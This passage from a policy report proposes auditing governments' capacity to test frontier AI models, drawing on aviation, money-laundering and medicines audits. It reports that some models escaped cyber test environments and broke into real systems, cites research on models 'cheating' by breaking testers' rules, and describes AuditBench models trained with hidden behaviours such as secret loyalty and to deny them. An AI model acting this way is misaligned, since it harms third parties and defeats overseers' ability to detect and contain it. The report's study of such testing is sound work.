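Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted a senior American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't always have prevented the British testers from testing models before release, because they had done so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

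The White House then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

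The interruption was short, but an auditor who visited in late September would have found skilled testers without access to some of the newest models. The testers had not caused this and could do little to fix it. An aviation regulator is in a stronger position, because a foreign airline has to bring its aircraft to the country and ask for permission to fly there. Outsiders also cannot tell how many new models the institute can test, because the government does not disclose which ones the institute has access to. Narayan cites commercial and security sensitivities as the reason.

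The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It also works through agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

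Under these newer agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. These versions are important for testing dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to help build a weapon may still be able to help, and a tester who gets only refusals can't tell how much help it would give someone who bypassed its safeguards.

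American developers also have reasons to cooperate with CAISI that are not in any agreement. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A company that has seen this will probably be reluctant to refuse CAISI, and the British institute has no comparable power over it.

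### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a right to test models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Model developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to assess whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, so the law allows for more than black-box tests.

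Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they take effect at a later stage. The AI Act does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office to assess a model before releasing it, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. The Office can ask to see an unreleased model, as the British institute does, but the developer can probably refuse. A model that its developer offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, is probably outside the Commission's powers.

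So Britain may see a dangerous model before the public does and be unable to stop its release, while the Commission could have it withdrawn after people have used it. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), withdrawal comes too late, because copies will already be on other people's computers. The Commission has also had its powers for only a few months, and to use its legal right to test models, it needs people who know how to test them.

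### What the other members have done

The network's joint tests give some idea of what its other members can do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three published exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, based on the reports on them. The table gives the paper's counts.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises in which it ran models | Main work |
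|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Led or co-led all three |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | Led or co-led all three, including the cyber tests |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | Repeated tests in Mandarin and ran cyber tests |
| United States | 2 | 1 | Co-led the first exercise |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | Co-led the language tests and repeated them in Japanese |
| France | 2 | 1 | Supplied a cyber benchmark and new tasks on fraud and data leaks |
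| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Translated cyber tests and varied the settings of fraud tests |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 1 | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | Translated prompts and analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | Wrote tasks on fraud and analysed results in Kiswahili |

A government can therefore appear as a participant in an international test without having run a model. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and led the scoring and analysis. Adan and colleagues argue that this kind of participation leaves a country dependent on others, because it cannot choose what to test or repeat a test when a new model comes out.

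National wealth doesn't explain the pattern. Canada is rich but ran no models, while Singapore, a city-state, ran them in every exercise. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the others', and that Canada may have chosen its role. The table is best read as a record of what each institute has shown in public. Canada may well be able to run a model, but other governments can't tell from the joint tests.

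### One demanding test: a simulated attack on a company

Running a model through a public set of questions is fairly easy. The UK AI Security Institute did much harder work when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker must chain dozens of steps across many machines.

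To test that, the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Because that figure is an estimate, it allows only a rough comparison between the model and a professional hacker.

The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. In each attempt, it could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

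A less thorough testing body could easily have missed this. If the true chance of success is 30 per cent, a team that makes one attempt has a 70 per cent chance of seeing the model fail. The chance that every attempt fails is still 34 per cent with three attempts, and about 3 per cent with ten. Ten attempts at the full budget use a billion tokens for one model on one simulated network, in addition to the work of building the network.

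Even ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. Three successes in ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. The average of 22 steps is more informative in one respect, because it also reflects how far the model got when it failed.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model and reported that it finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, the rise from three to six could be luck, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that the earlier one had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. If other governments had applied the first result to every version of Mythos Preview, they would have underestimated what the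 later one could do.

The institute concludes from the first result that the model can at least attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the earlier version of the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. The institute therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A careless tester could have reported that reassuring but unfounded conclusion.

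The institute expects that the simulation will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, because its networks have no defences. It plans to build networks with active monitoring and a response to intrusions. An AI testing body has to keep replacing its best tests, unlike an aviation regulator, which can use a good inspection checklist for years.

### Where the joint tests agreed and where they did not

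The network's three exercises are the nearest thing to evidence on whether two capable testing bodies get similar answers from the same model.

In a pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model that all three could run themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples.

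The three teams shared their code and the model's answers, and found that the gap arose because they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how long it could reason. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. If Singapore had worked alone, it would have published a score that understated the model's ability, with no sign of the error.

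The second comparison used a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and the teams deliberately prompted the model differently to see how much it mattered. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions. The American team spent longer refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore's test, 73.3 in Britain's and 82.7 in the American one. If a treaty required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more on such a test, only the American result would have triggered them, although all three teams tested the same model and none had made a mistake.

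When teams get different scores on a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually the one to believe, because a determined criminal will also look for the best way to prompt the model. But nobody knows when to stop looking for better prompts. A testing body with more time will tend to get higher scores, so differences between governments' results will partly reflect their budgets.

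In the second exercise, the members used the UK institute's software, Inspect, and agreed in advance how to prompt the model in the cyber tests, which saved them time reconciling results afterwards (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). But governments that run the same code can repeat the same error, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Singapore ran the language tests in all ten languages and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them, so much of the exercise did not compare testers.

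Scoring the answers caused more trouble than running the model. The members had another AI model grade the answers, then had human reviewers check the grades. In six of the ten languages, the reviewers disagreed with the model's grades more than 5 per cent of the time, according to Adan and colleagues, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent). The reviewers also disagreed among themselves about what counted as a harmful answer, even with detailed guides.

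The gap was larger in the third exercise, which tested agents, models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* is the full report, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* summarises it. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases about whether the agent had behaved safely. In most languages the graders were more lenient than the reviewers, so a government that left the scoring to a model would tend to overstate an agent's safety. Adan and colleagues note that the graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institution took part, so the network tested two of India's main languages without the people best placed to check the results.

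In the cyber part, the British, Australian and EU teams started from identical settings and then varied them. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The members warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and less than a year later Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A government that had written the 2025 limit of 2.5 million tokens into its rules would have stopped Mythos Preview at a fortieth of what the UK institute allowed.

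The same teams found faults in their own test environment. The two models hit bugs in the simulated computers on between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the bugs may have lowered their success rates. A failure caused by a bug counts the same in the final score as one caused by a lack of skill, so only someone who reads the detailed record of each attempt can tell them apart.

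The exercises show that capable teams can get different results from the same model, and can often explain the difference if they share their code and records. They are weaker evidence about the tests that matter most, because most of the models were open, so any government could download them, and most of the tests were public. The institutes chose these models and tests to compare methods, not to decide whether a model was fit for release. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025.

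The network has since written its first good-practice guidance, which covers how to make evaluations comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. In a paper published alongside it, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical and biological weapons. Withholding this material is sensible, but it removes the remedy that worked in the first exercise. Two governments that disagree about whether a model can help build a biological weapon may be unwilling to show each other their test questions.

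### Keeping the model inside the test

To test whether a model can break into a network, testers have to let it try on a simulated one. If the simulated network has a way out to the internet, the model may attack real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an environment built to test their cyber capabilities and had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

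Anthropic then reviewed its own cyber tests and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the cause appears to have been a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner that helped run the tests, rather than a deliberate escape by the models.

Public testers also have to plan for models that ignore their instructions. The UK institute has published research on what it calls cheating, in which a model goes outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. According to Mondaq, the research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, particularly in cybersecurity. Internet access makes a test more realistic, because a real attacker would have it, but it also means a mistake can affect systems outside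 the test. That risk is greater when the developer has removed the model's safeguards for testing. Containment is therefore as much a part of testing capacity as access or skilled staff, and a developer has good reason to withhold its most capable model from a government that cannot contain it.

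## What an audit of AI testing capacity would ask

An auditor could turn each of these needs, from containment to legal access, into yes-or-no questions, as ICAO does for aviation. The 18 questions below are illustrative, not an existing audit tool. They follow ICAO's eight critical elements because almost any regulator has to write rules, hire competent people, make decisions and enforce them.

Others have proposed parts of such an audit. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international organisation that would certify states instead of firms. The organisation would check whether a state had adopted international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. The paper sketches what those standards might require of developers and data centres, but gives less detail on how an auditor would examine the regulator. *International Agreements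 on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. Such a treaty would depend heavily on each institute's competence.

The closest existing exercise is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which rates how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Its researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then gave it a tier from S (the best) to D on each of 22 indicators. Only five countries reached the top two tiers for control over deployment. But the researchers did not inspect any regulator's files, and they counted work by companies as well as governments. A country can therefore earn a high tier for adversarial testing because its AI developers publish their own results, even if its government could not test a model.

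### What the state has to set up

| Element | Sample question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| CE-1, legal access to models | Can the testing body examine a frontier model before release without the developer's consent? | The law, and the dates on which the body requested and received its last five models |
| CE-1 | Does this right cover versions without safeguards and, where a test needs them, the model's internal workings? | The law, and the access log of a completed test |
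| CE-2, testing rules | Can a developer tell from the rules whether its model needs a test? | Published criteria, and a list of the models that met them in the past year |
| CE-2 | Do the rules guarantee a minimum testing period? | The rule, and the start and end dates of recent tests |
| CE-3, an independent and funded body | Can the body deliver an unwelcome result without approval from officials who promote the AI industry? | Its charter, and the draft and final versions of a critical report |
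| CE-3 | Does it have enough money and posts for the models it expects? | A staffing calculation, three years of accounts and a list of vacancies |
| CE-3 | Do staff declare shares in developers and job offers from them? | The declarations, and a case in which the body took someone off a test |
| CE-4, qualified evaluators | Has the body set minimum qualifications for each kind of test? | The requirements, and the training records of the people who ran the last test |
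| CE-4 | Can its evaluators find a dangerous capability that the organiser knows is there? | Results of a recent proficiency test |
| CE-5, methods, computing power and facilities | Could another competent team repeat a test from the records? | A second team's rerun of a past test that the auditor chose |
| CE-5 | Does the body have enough computing power for a full test? | The computing bill for the last one, and the capacity reserved for the next |
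| CE-5 | Can it contain a model that attacks networks and protect the model from thieves? | Reports by outside specialists who tried to break in and out |

The British and American institutes would fail the question about consent. The European Commission probably would too, because its right to test may not reach unreleased models. Britain would fail even though its institute has tested many models before release, because the question measures what a state can count on when a developer, or the developer's government, would rather not cooperate. In September 2026, Britain learned that it could count on little in that situation.

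The minimum testing period is there because a tester can have full access but too little time to use it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that developers have limited what outside evaluators learn about a model and set them very short deadlines. A body that receives a model on Thursday for release on Monday can run a few public benchmarks over the weekend, but it can't build a simulated company network and let the model attack it ten times.

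ICAO recommends that states use a set method to work out how many safety staff they need, and a testing body could do the same. Suppose it expects 12 models a year, and each needs a team of four for six weeks in each of six risk areas. That is 1,728 person-weeks of work, or about 39 evaluators working 44 weeks a year, before any retesting or research. An auditor could compare this figure with the payroll and, if it listed only 15 evaluators, ask the body to explain the gap.

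Qualifications are harder to judge, because few people have tested frontier models for long and the job has no established licence. The table includes a practical test because a record of attending a training course doesn't show whether someone can elicit capabilities that a model doesn't readily display.

The auditor should choose which past test the second team reruns, since the body would offer its tidiest file. The records will need to be very complete. Some testers now use one AI model to invent scenarios for the model under test and a third to grade the outcome. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behavior such a system elicits can depend on the context given to the model that invents the scenarios. If the records omit that context, the second team could copy every other setting and still get a different result.

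### What the state then has to do

| Element | Sample question | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| CE-6, a decision before release | Does a named official decide whether the model may go ahead? | Signed decisions that are older than the releases |
| CE-6 | Did the body set its danger thresholds before it saw the results? | Dated thresholds, and the test report |
| CE-7, retesting after release | Does the body retest when the developer changes the model or connects it to new tools? | The rule for retests, and reports on the last three updates |
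| CE-7 | Does it repeat some of the tests that it leaves to developers or private evaluators? | Both sets of results, including those that disagree |
| CE-8, power to act on results | Can the state delay, restrict or withdraw a model? | The law, and either a record of its use or a timed exercise |
| CE-8 | Does the state check that the developer's correction works? | The finding, the correction and the retest |

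A release decision also needs stated limits. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to include the version the evaluators examined, its permitted uses, the tools connected to it and anything left out of the evaluation. The finding would apply only within those limits. A model approved for use as a chatbot would need another review before a bank connected it to a payment system.

The question about repeating other people's tests adapts ICAO's rule on supervising delegates, since most testing bodies will have to leave some tests to developers. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, 10 of which are wrong. If the testing body reruns 20 of the 200 tests at random, it has about a 66 per cent chance of catching at least one error. That is decent protection for a tenth of the work of rerunning them all, provided the developer doesn't know which tests the body will choose.

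For CE-8, an auditor would ideally see a case in which the state found a danger, restricted the model and lifted the restriction once the developer had fixed the problem. A state may have no such case because no danger arose or because it ignored one. The World Internet Conference places a state in either of its top two tiers on deployment control only if there has been an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024. This avoids giving credit for powers that exist only on paper, but it also marks down a state whose developers have given it no reason to intervene.

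A timed exercise would be fairer. Auditors could give the testing body a fictional result showing that a model due for release in two days gives real help with making a nerve agent. They would then record who has the authority to stop the release, whether that person can be reached, and how long the legal order takes. The exercise can reveal that nobody in the government knows whose decision it is, though it can't show that a minister would act the same way with an actual company and jobs at stake.

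### Two states with the same average

Suppose the full audit has ten questions for each element, and two invented states get the following numbers right.

| | Laws (CE-1) | Testing rules (CE-2) | Testing body (CE-3) | Evaluators (CE-4) | Methods and equipment (CE-5) | Release decisions (CE-6) | Retesting (CE-7) | Action on results (CE-8) | All 80 questions | CE-6 to CE-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
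| State A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 33% |
| State B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 70% | 77% |

States A and B each have 56 satisfactory answers out of 80, so their average scores are the same even though their strengths differ. State A has excellent laws, a well-funded institute and good laboratories, but it rarely decides anything before a release, seldom retests and hardly ever acts on a bad result. State B has less complete laws and equipment, but it uses what it has.

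Both states fail under a strict reading of the FAA's all-elements rule, because neither has satisfactory answers on every element. Another government would learn only that both are imperfect. AI testing is so young a field that every state would probably fail under a strict rule, which would make the rating of little use.

Requiring a minimum score on each element separates the two states. If the minimum is 6 out of 10, State B passes and State A fails on the last three elements. But the result depends a lot on which minimum the auditors choose. If it is 7, State B also fails, because its scores for laws and testing rules are too low.

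State B's pass is also fragile. If auditors wrongly failed one in 20 of the answers that deserve to pass, and never passed one that deserves to fail, State B would drop below 6 in at least one element about 55 per cent of the time, mostly because it has no marks to spare on CE-1 and CE-2. Any audit with minimums therefore needs something like the FAA's final discussions, in which the state can challenge a finding before it counts.

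The minimum also doesn't depend on which questions a state fails. State B would pass even if one of its four failures on CE-1 was that its testing body had no right to see a model before release. The World Internet Conference handles this by naming the combinations of facts that a country needs for each tier instead of counting them. An audit of testing bodies could combine the two methods, with a minimum of 6 for each element and a short list of questions that every state must pass.

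Even then, a single pass or fail would hide differences that other governments need to know about. A government that will make its own decision about a model and only needs reliable measurements might prefer a report from State A, which has better evaluators and laboratories. A government that wants to accept another state's decision to allow a release should prefer State B. The audit ought to publish the marks for each element so that each government can check the ones relevant to it.

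### Auditing without agreed standards

The main objection to all this is that AI testing, unlike aviation, has few agreed standards for an auditor to apply.

Standards bodies have mostly worked on matters other than testing frontier AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that it is a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists two standards for tests: ISO/IEC TS 4213, on how well a model sorts things into categories, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, on how well a neural network withstands deliberate attacks. A laboratory could follow both test standards fully without finding out whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent.

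The World Internet Conference found that 16 of its 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but a country can qualify without addressing dangerous capabilities. It needs only to have national AI standards of some kind, belong to the international standards committee on AI and do one more thing, such as run a certification scheme. The network of testing bodies has published guidance on good practice, but this kind of guidance doesn't set a limit on how much help a model can give with a biological weapon.

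Lawmakers in the United States are acting before standards exist. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Under California's SB 813, private evaluators can earn an official designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods", although no developer has to use them. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing either AI tools or their evaluators.

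California's answer is to check the process, and an audit of governments could do the same. By a rough count, an auditor could answer 14 of the 18 sample questions from laws, dates, accounts and files, without having to decide what makes a good test. For example, dates would show whether the decision came before the release. The exceptions are the practical test of the evaluators, the rerun of a past test, and the questions on computing power and containment, for which someone has to decide how much is enough.

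This is a good reply, but a process audit can't certify that a serious testing operation gets the right answer. In the joint test on school mathematics, Singapore's institute had competent staff, written methods and complete records, so it would presumably have passed every process question. Its first score was still wrong, and the teams found out only because two others had run the same test. Even so, a process audit is very useful because it can identify governments that have no serious testing operation.

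Aviation has the same weakness, as the 737 MAX showed, but it matters more in AI testing. The basic method for inspecting an airline's maintenance is decades old, so a well-organized regulator is usually a fairly good one. A well-organized AI testing institute may still be using a method that is found a year later to have missed much of what models could do.

The audit might also lack legitimacy, because nearly all its questions about AI testing would rest on guidance or something weaker, and the experts who reviewed ICAO's audits objected to such questions even in aviation. The participating governments could address this by adopting the list of questions itself as their agreed minimum. They would then have a standard for testing bodies without first settling the science of testing models.

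A small group could probably agree on such a list fairly soon. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers standards written by the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety. It rates that route high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. That trade-off seems acceptable if the group applies the list only to its own members, but would be much harder to defend if the group used it to judge countries that had no part in writing it.

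### Questions that go out of date

ICAO's 2020 list of questions was in use for three and a half years, but measured AI capabilities have recently doubled within months. METR, a research organisation, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, this length has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, it would double more than ten times in three and a half years, from one hour to over 1,400. The trend may well not last that long, but a single year of it would mean an eightfold increase.

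ICAO gave states more than eight months to get used to its new audit questions. That much notice is sensible in aviation, but it would be a problem in an audit of AI testing capacity, because AI capabilities double twice in eight months.

How quickly the audit's questions become outdated depends on their wording. "Does the body allow at least 100 million tokens per attempt?" would have been demanding in the spring of 2026 but may soon be lax. It will still be worth asking in 2030, "Has the body shown that a larger token budget no longer changes the result?" Questions about the law, independence, records and enforcement should last for years because they concern governments, which change slowly.

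The tests need constant replacement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks degrade faster than researchers can replace them, because of saturation (models reach the top scores), contamination (models see the questions in training) and pressure to optimise for the test. It recommends permanent institutions that keep refreshing their evaluations, rather than a fixed set of benchmarks. An auditor could check for this by asking which tests the body has retired in the past year and what it uses instead, since a body that has retired none is probably measuring something that no longer matters.

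Someone also has to keep the audit's technical questions up to date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes a standing board to develop and revise methods for auditing AI. In an audit of governments, such a board could revise the questions on staff, methods and facilities every year and the legal questions every four or five years. Ratings on the technical questions would likewise need to expire sooner than ratings on the legal ones, because a two-year-old finding that a testing body had enough computing power would be about as misleading as ICAO's ten-year-old scores.

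Frequently revising the audit questions makes it hard to compare this year's marks with last year's. That is a real loss for a government that wants to show progress, but keeping questions that no longer separate good testers from bad would be worse.

### What money-laundering and medicines audits add

ICAO mostly asks whether a state has a system and uses it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also asks whether the system works. Its assessors give one set of marks for a country's laws and another for effectiveness, which they judge against 11 "immediate outcomes". One is that the authorities investigate money laundering and offenders face real punishment. A country with a perfect law on money laundering can get a poor mark for effectiveness because it has never convicted anyone.

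Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI certifier should assess outcomes in a similar way. One outcome might be that a testing body finds dangerous capabilities before outsiders do. The assessors could list the ten most serious capabilities or flaws discovered after release in the past two years, in models the body had tested, and count how many appear in its earlier reports. Another outcome might be that developers change or delay models because of the body's findings. State A in the example above would do poorly on this second measure, because its excellent laboratories have little effect on what companies release.

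Outcomes are harder to mark consistently than documents. Ten cases are a small sample, and a body that missed four of them may have faced harder models than one that missed two. A developer may also have delayed a model for its own reasons. FATF's assessors have to rely heavily on judgement, and a state that gets a bad mark will say they judged unfairly. Outcome marks would still give other governments information that a count of laws and manuals cannot, so they belong beside the marks for the eight elements.

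A better way to present the result is the scale of four maturity levels that the World Health Organization (WHO) uses for national medicines regulators. WHO places each regulator on the scale by assessing functions such as licensing medicines, inspecting factories and testing products in laboratories. A level 3 regulator has a stable, well-functioning system, and a level 4 regulator has advanced performance and keeps improving. WHO evaluates a regulator's performance further before listing it as one that others can rely on.

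Levels avoid the FAA's all-or-nothing rating and give more information than a percentage. A hypothetical scale for AI testing might put a body at level 1 if it can read and question another country's test report, at level 2 if it can run established tests itself, at level 3 if it can design new tests and get its government to act on them, and at level 4 if others adopt its methods. A government at level 1 would know what to work on next and could point to the progress it had already made.

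### Testing the testers

Laboratory accreditation goes further than any of these by checking whether a laboratory's results are correct. In a proficiency test for lead in drinking water, an organiser who knows how much lead is in a set of samples sends them to the laboratory, then compares its measurements with the true values. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, laboratories are expected to take part in such tests where suitable ones exist.

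In an AI version, the organiser would send each testing body a set of model variants, having hidden a capability in some of them. This capability should be a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, because training a model to be good at real weapons would create the danger the tests are meant to find. It could be detailed knowledge of how to make an invented poison, for example. The body would report which variants have the capability, and the organiser would mark the report.

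Suppose eight of the variants have the capability, and a body must correctly identify at least six of them to pass. A body with no skill that tosses a coin for each variant has 256 equally likely sets of answers for those eight. It gets exactly six right in 28 of these sets, seven in 8 and all eight in 1, so it passes in 37 of the 256, or 14.5 per cent of the time. If 20 such bodies took the test, about three would pass.

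The test can also be unfair to good bodies. With eight dangerous variants and a pass mark of six, a body that finds 80 per cent of such capabilities would fail about 20 per cent of the time. With 24 dangerous variants and a pass mark of 17, that body would pass 91 per cent of the time, while one that guessed by tossing a coin would pass only 3.2 per cent of the time. Each extra variant requires training by the organiser and weeks of work by every participant, but a test with only eight is weak evidence of a body's ability.

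These figures ignore false alarms. A body that declared every model dangerous would get full marks, so the organiser has to include harmless variants without saying how many. If there are eight harmless variants and the body may wrongly flag no more than two, the chance of passing by coin toss falls to 2.1 per cent, and a body that flags every model always fails.

False alarms matter even more outside the test, where dangerous models are presumably less common. If 10 of 200 models were dangerous, a body that finds 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong, and developers and ministers would soon ignore them.

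Researchers have already built something close to the sample set. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), they trained 56 variants of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour and trained the models not to confess when asked. They gave an AI investigator a fixed budget to question each variant and up to ten guesses at what was wrong with it. The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat access and 58 per cent with the best of the extra tools, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts.

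The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of it. An organiser could therefore make the same testing body look excellent or mediocre by choosing different variants. If the 24 variants share a training method, they also count for fewer than 24 independent trials, because a body that misses one will tend to miss the others. The organiser should mix the methods and report results for each.

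Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence when tried alone but did not help the investigator, which used them too little or could not tell the evidence from noise. Tools that read the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted it. This complicates CE-1 and CE-5, which give a testing body marks for deep access and good equipment. A body could have both and still find less than one that only prompts the model but does so more skilfully.

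*AuditBench* itself would not work as an official test. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms. It also allows ten guesses per model, which is generous. The planted behaviours are bad habits, whereas governments worry at least as much about dangerous skills. The models and their training data are also public, which helps research but lets a testing body learn the answers beforehand. An organiser would have to train new variants for each round and keep them secret until every participant had reported.

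## How small states pool inspectors, and whether they could pool AI testing

Most governments would score close to zero on an audit of AI testing capacity, because they have no testing body. In aviation, many ICAO members have too few aircraft to justify a full regulator, so some share inspectors, rules or a whole authority with their neighbours.

Small states struggle to staff safety inspections because the work is specialised. Suppose a country with one small airline needs inspectors in six specialties, such as flight operations, airworthiness and pilot licensing, and each specialty takes 30 days of work a year. That is 180 days in total, less than one full-time job, but it requires six differently qualified people. If six such countries share inspectors, each specialty provides 180 days of work a year, which one person can do. Together the countries need six inspectors instead of 36, and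 each inspector gets enough practice to stay good at the job.

A lack of money makes the problem worse. According to ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011), a small aviation industry may not bring in enough to pay for an effective regulator, government pay may be too low to attract experts, and the regulator may be unable to keep its experts' training up to date. Even a government determined enough to pass a good aviation law can't create enough work for a full-time specialist in dangerous cargo.

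### From advice to certificates

ICAO had identified 11 regional safety oversight organisations by May 2024. Their members give them very different powers. Radu (2017) distinguishes bodies that only advise and coordinate, bodies that assist states under a binding agreement, and bodies to which states have formally delegated the power to issue certificates and licences.

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, which national regulators set up in 1990, had no legal powers and could only coordinate its members. Many groups of states start with a similarly loose arrangement, often a project that ICAO manages for them. Such a project has no legal personality, so it can't sign an agreement with a donor in its own name.

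The next step is to share inspectors. ICAO describes a scheme in which inspectors stay on their own governments' payrolls and work for the regional body when it needs them. A small secretariat coordinates the inspections, which keeps costs down. But a government may not want to lend its only airworthiness inspector in a busy month.

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) and the East African Community's Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency go further, because each is based on a treaty and can carry out tasks for its members. PASO's *Audits and Inspections* describes the office's work as carrying out tasks that members have transferred to it, along with training and technical help. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority is closer to a full substitute for national regulators, and ICAO calls it a "Multistate Civil Aviation Authority".

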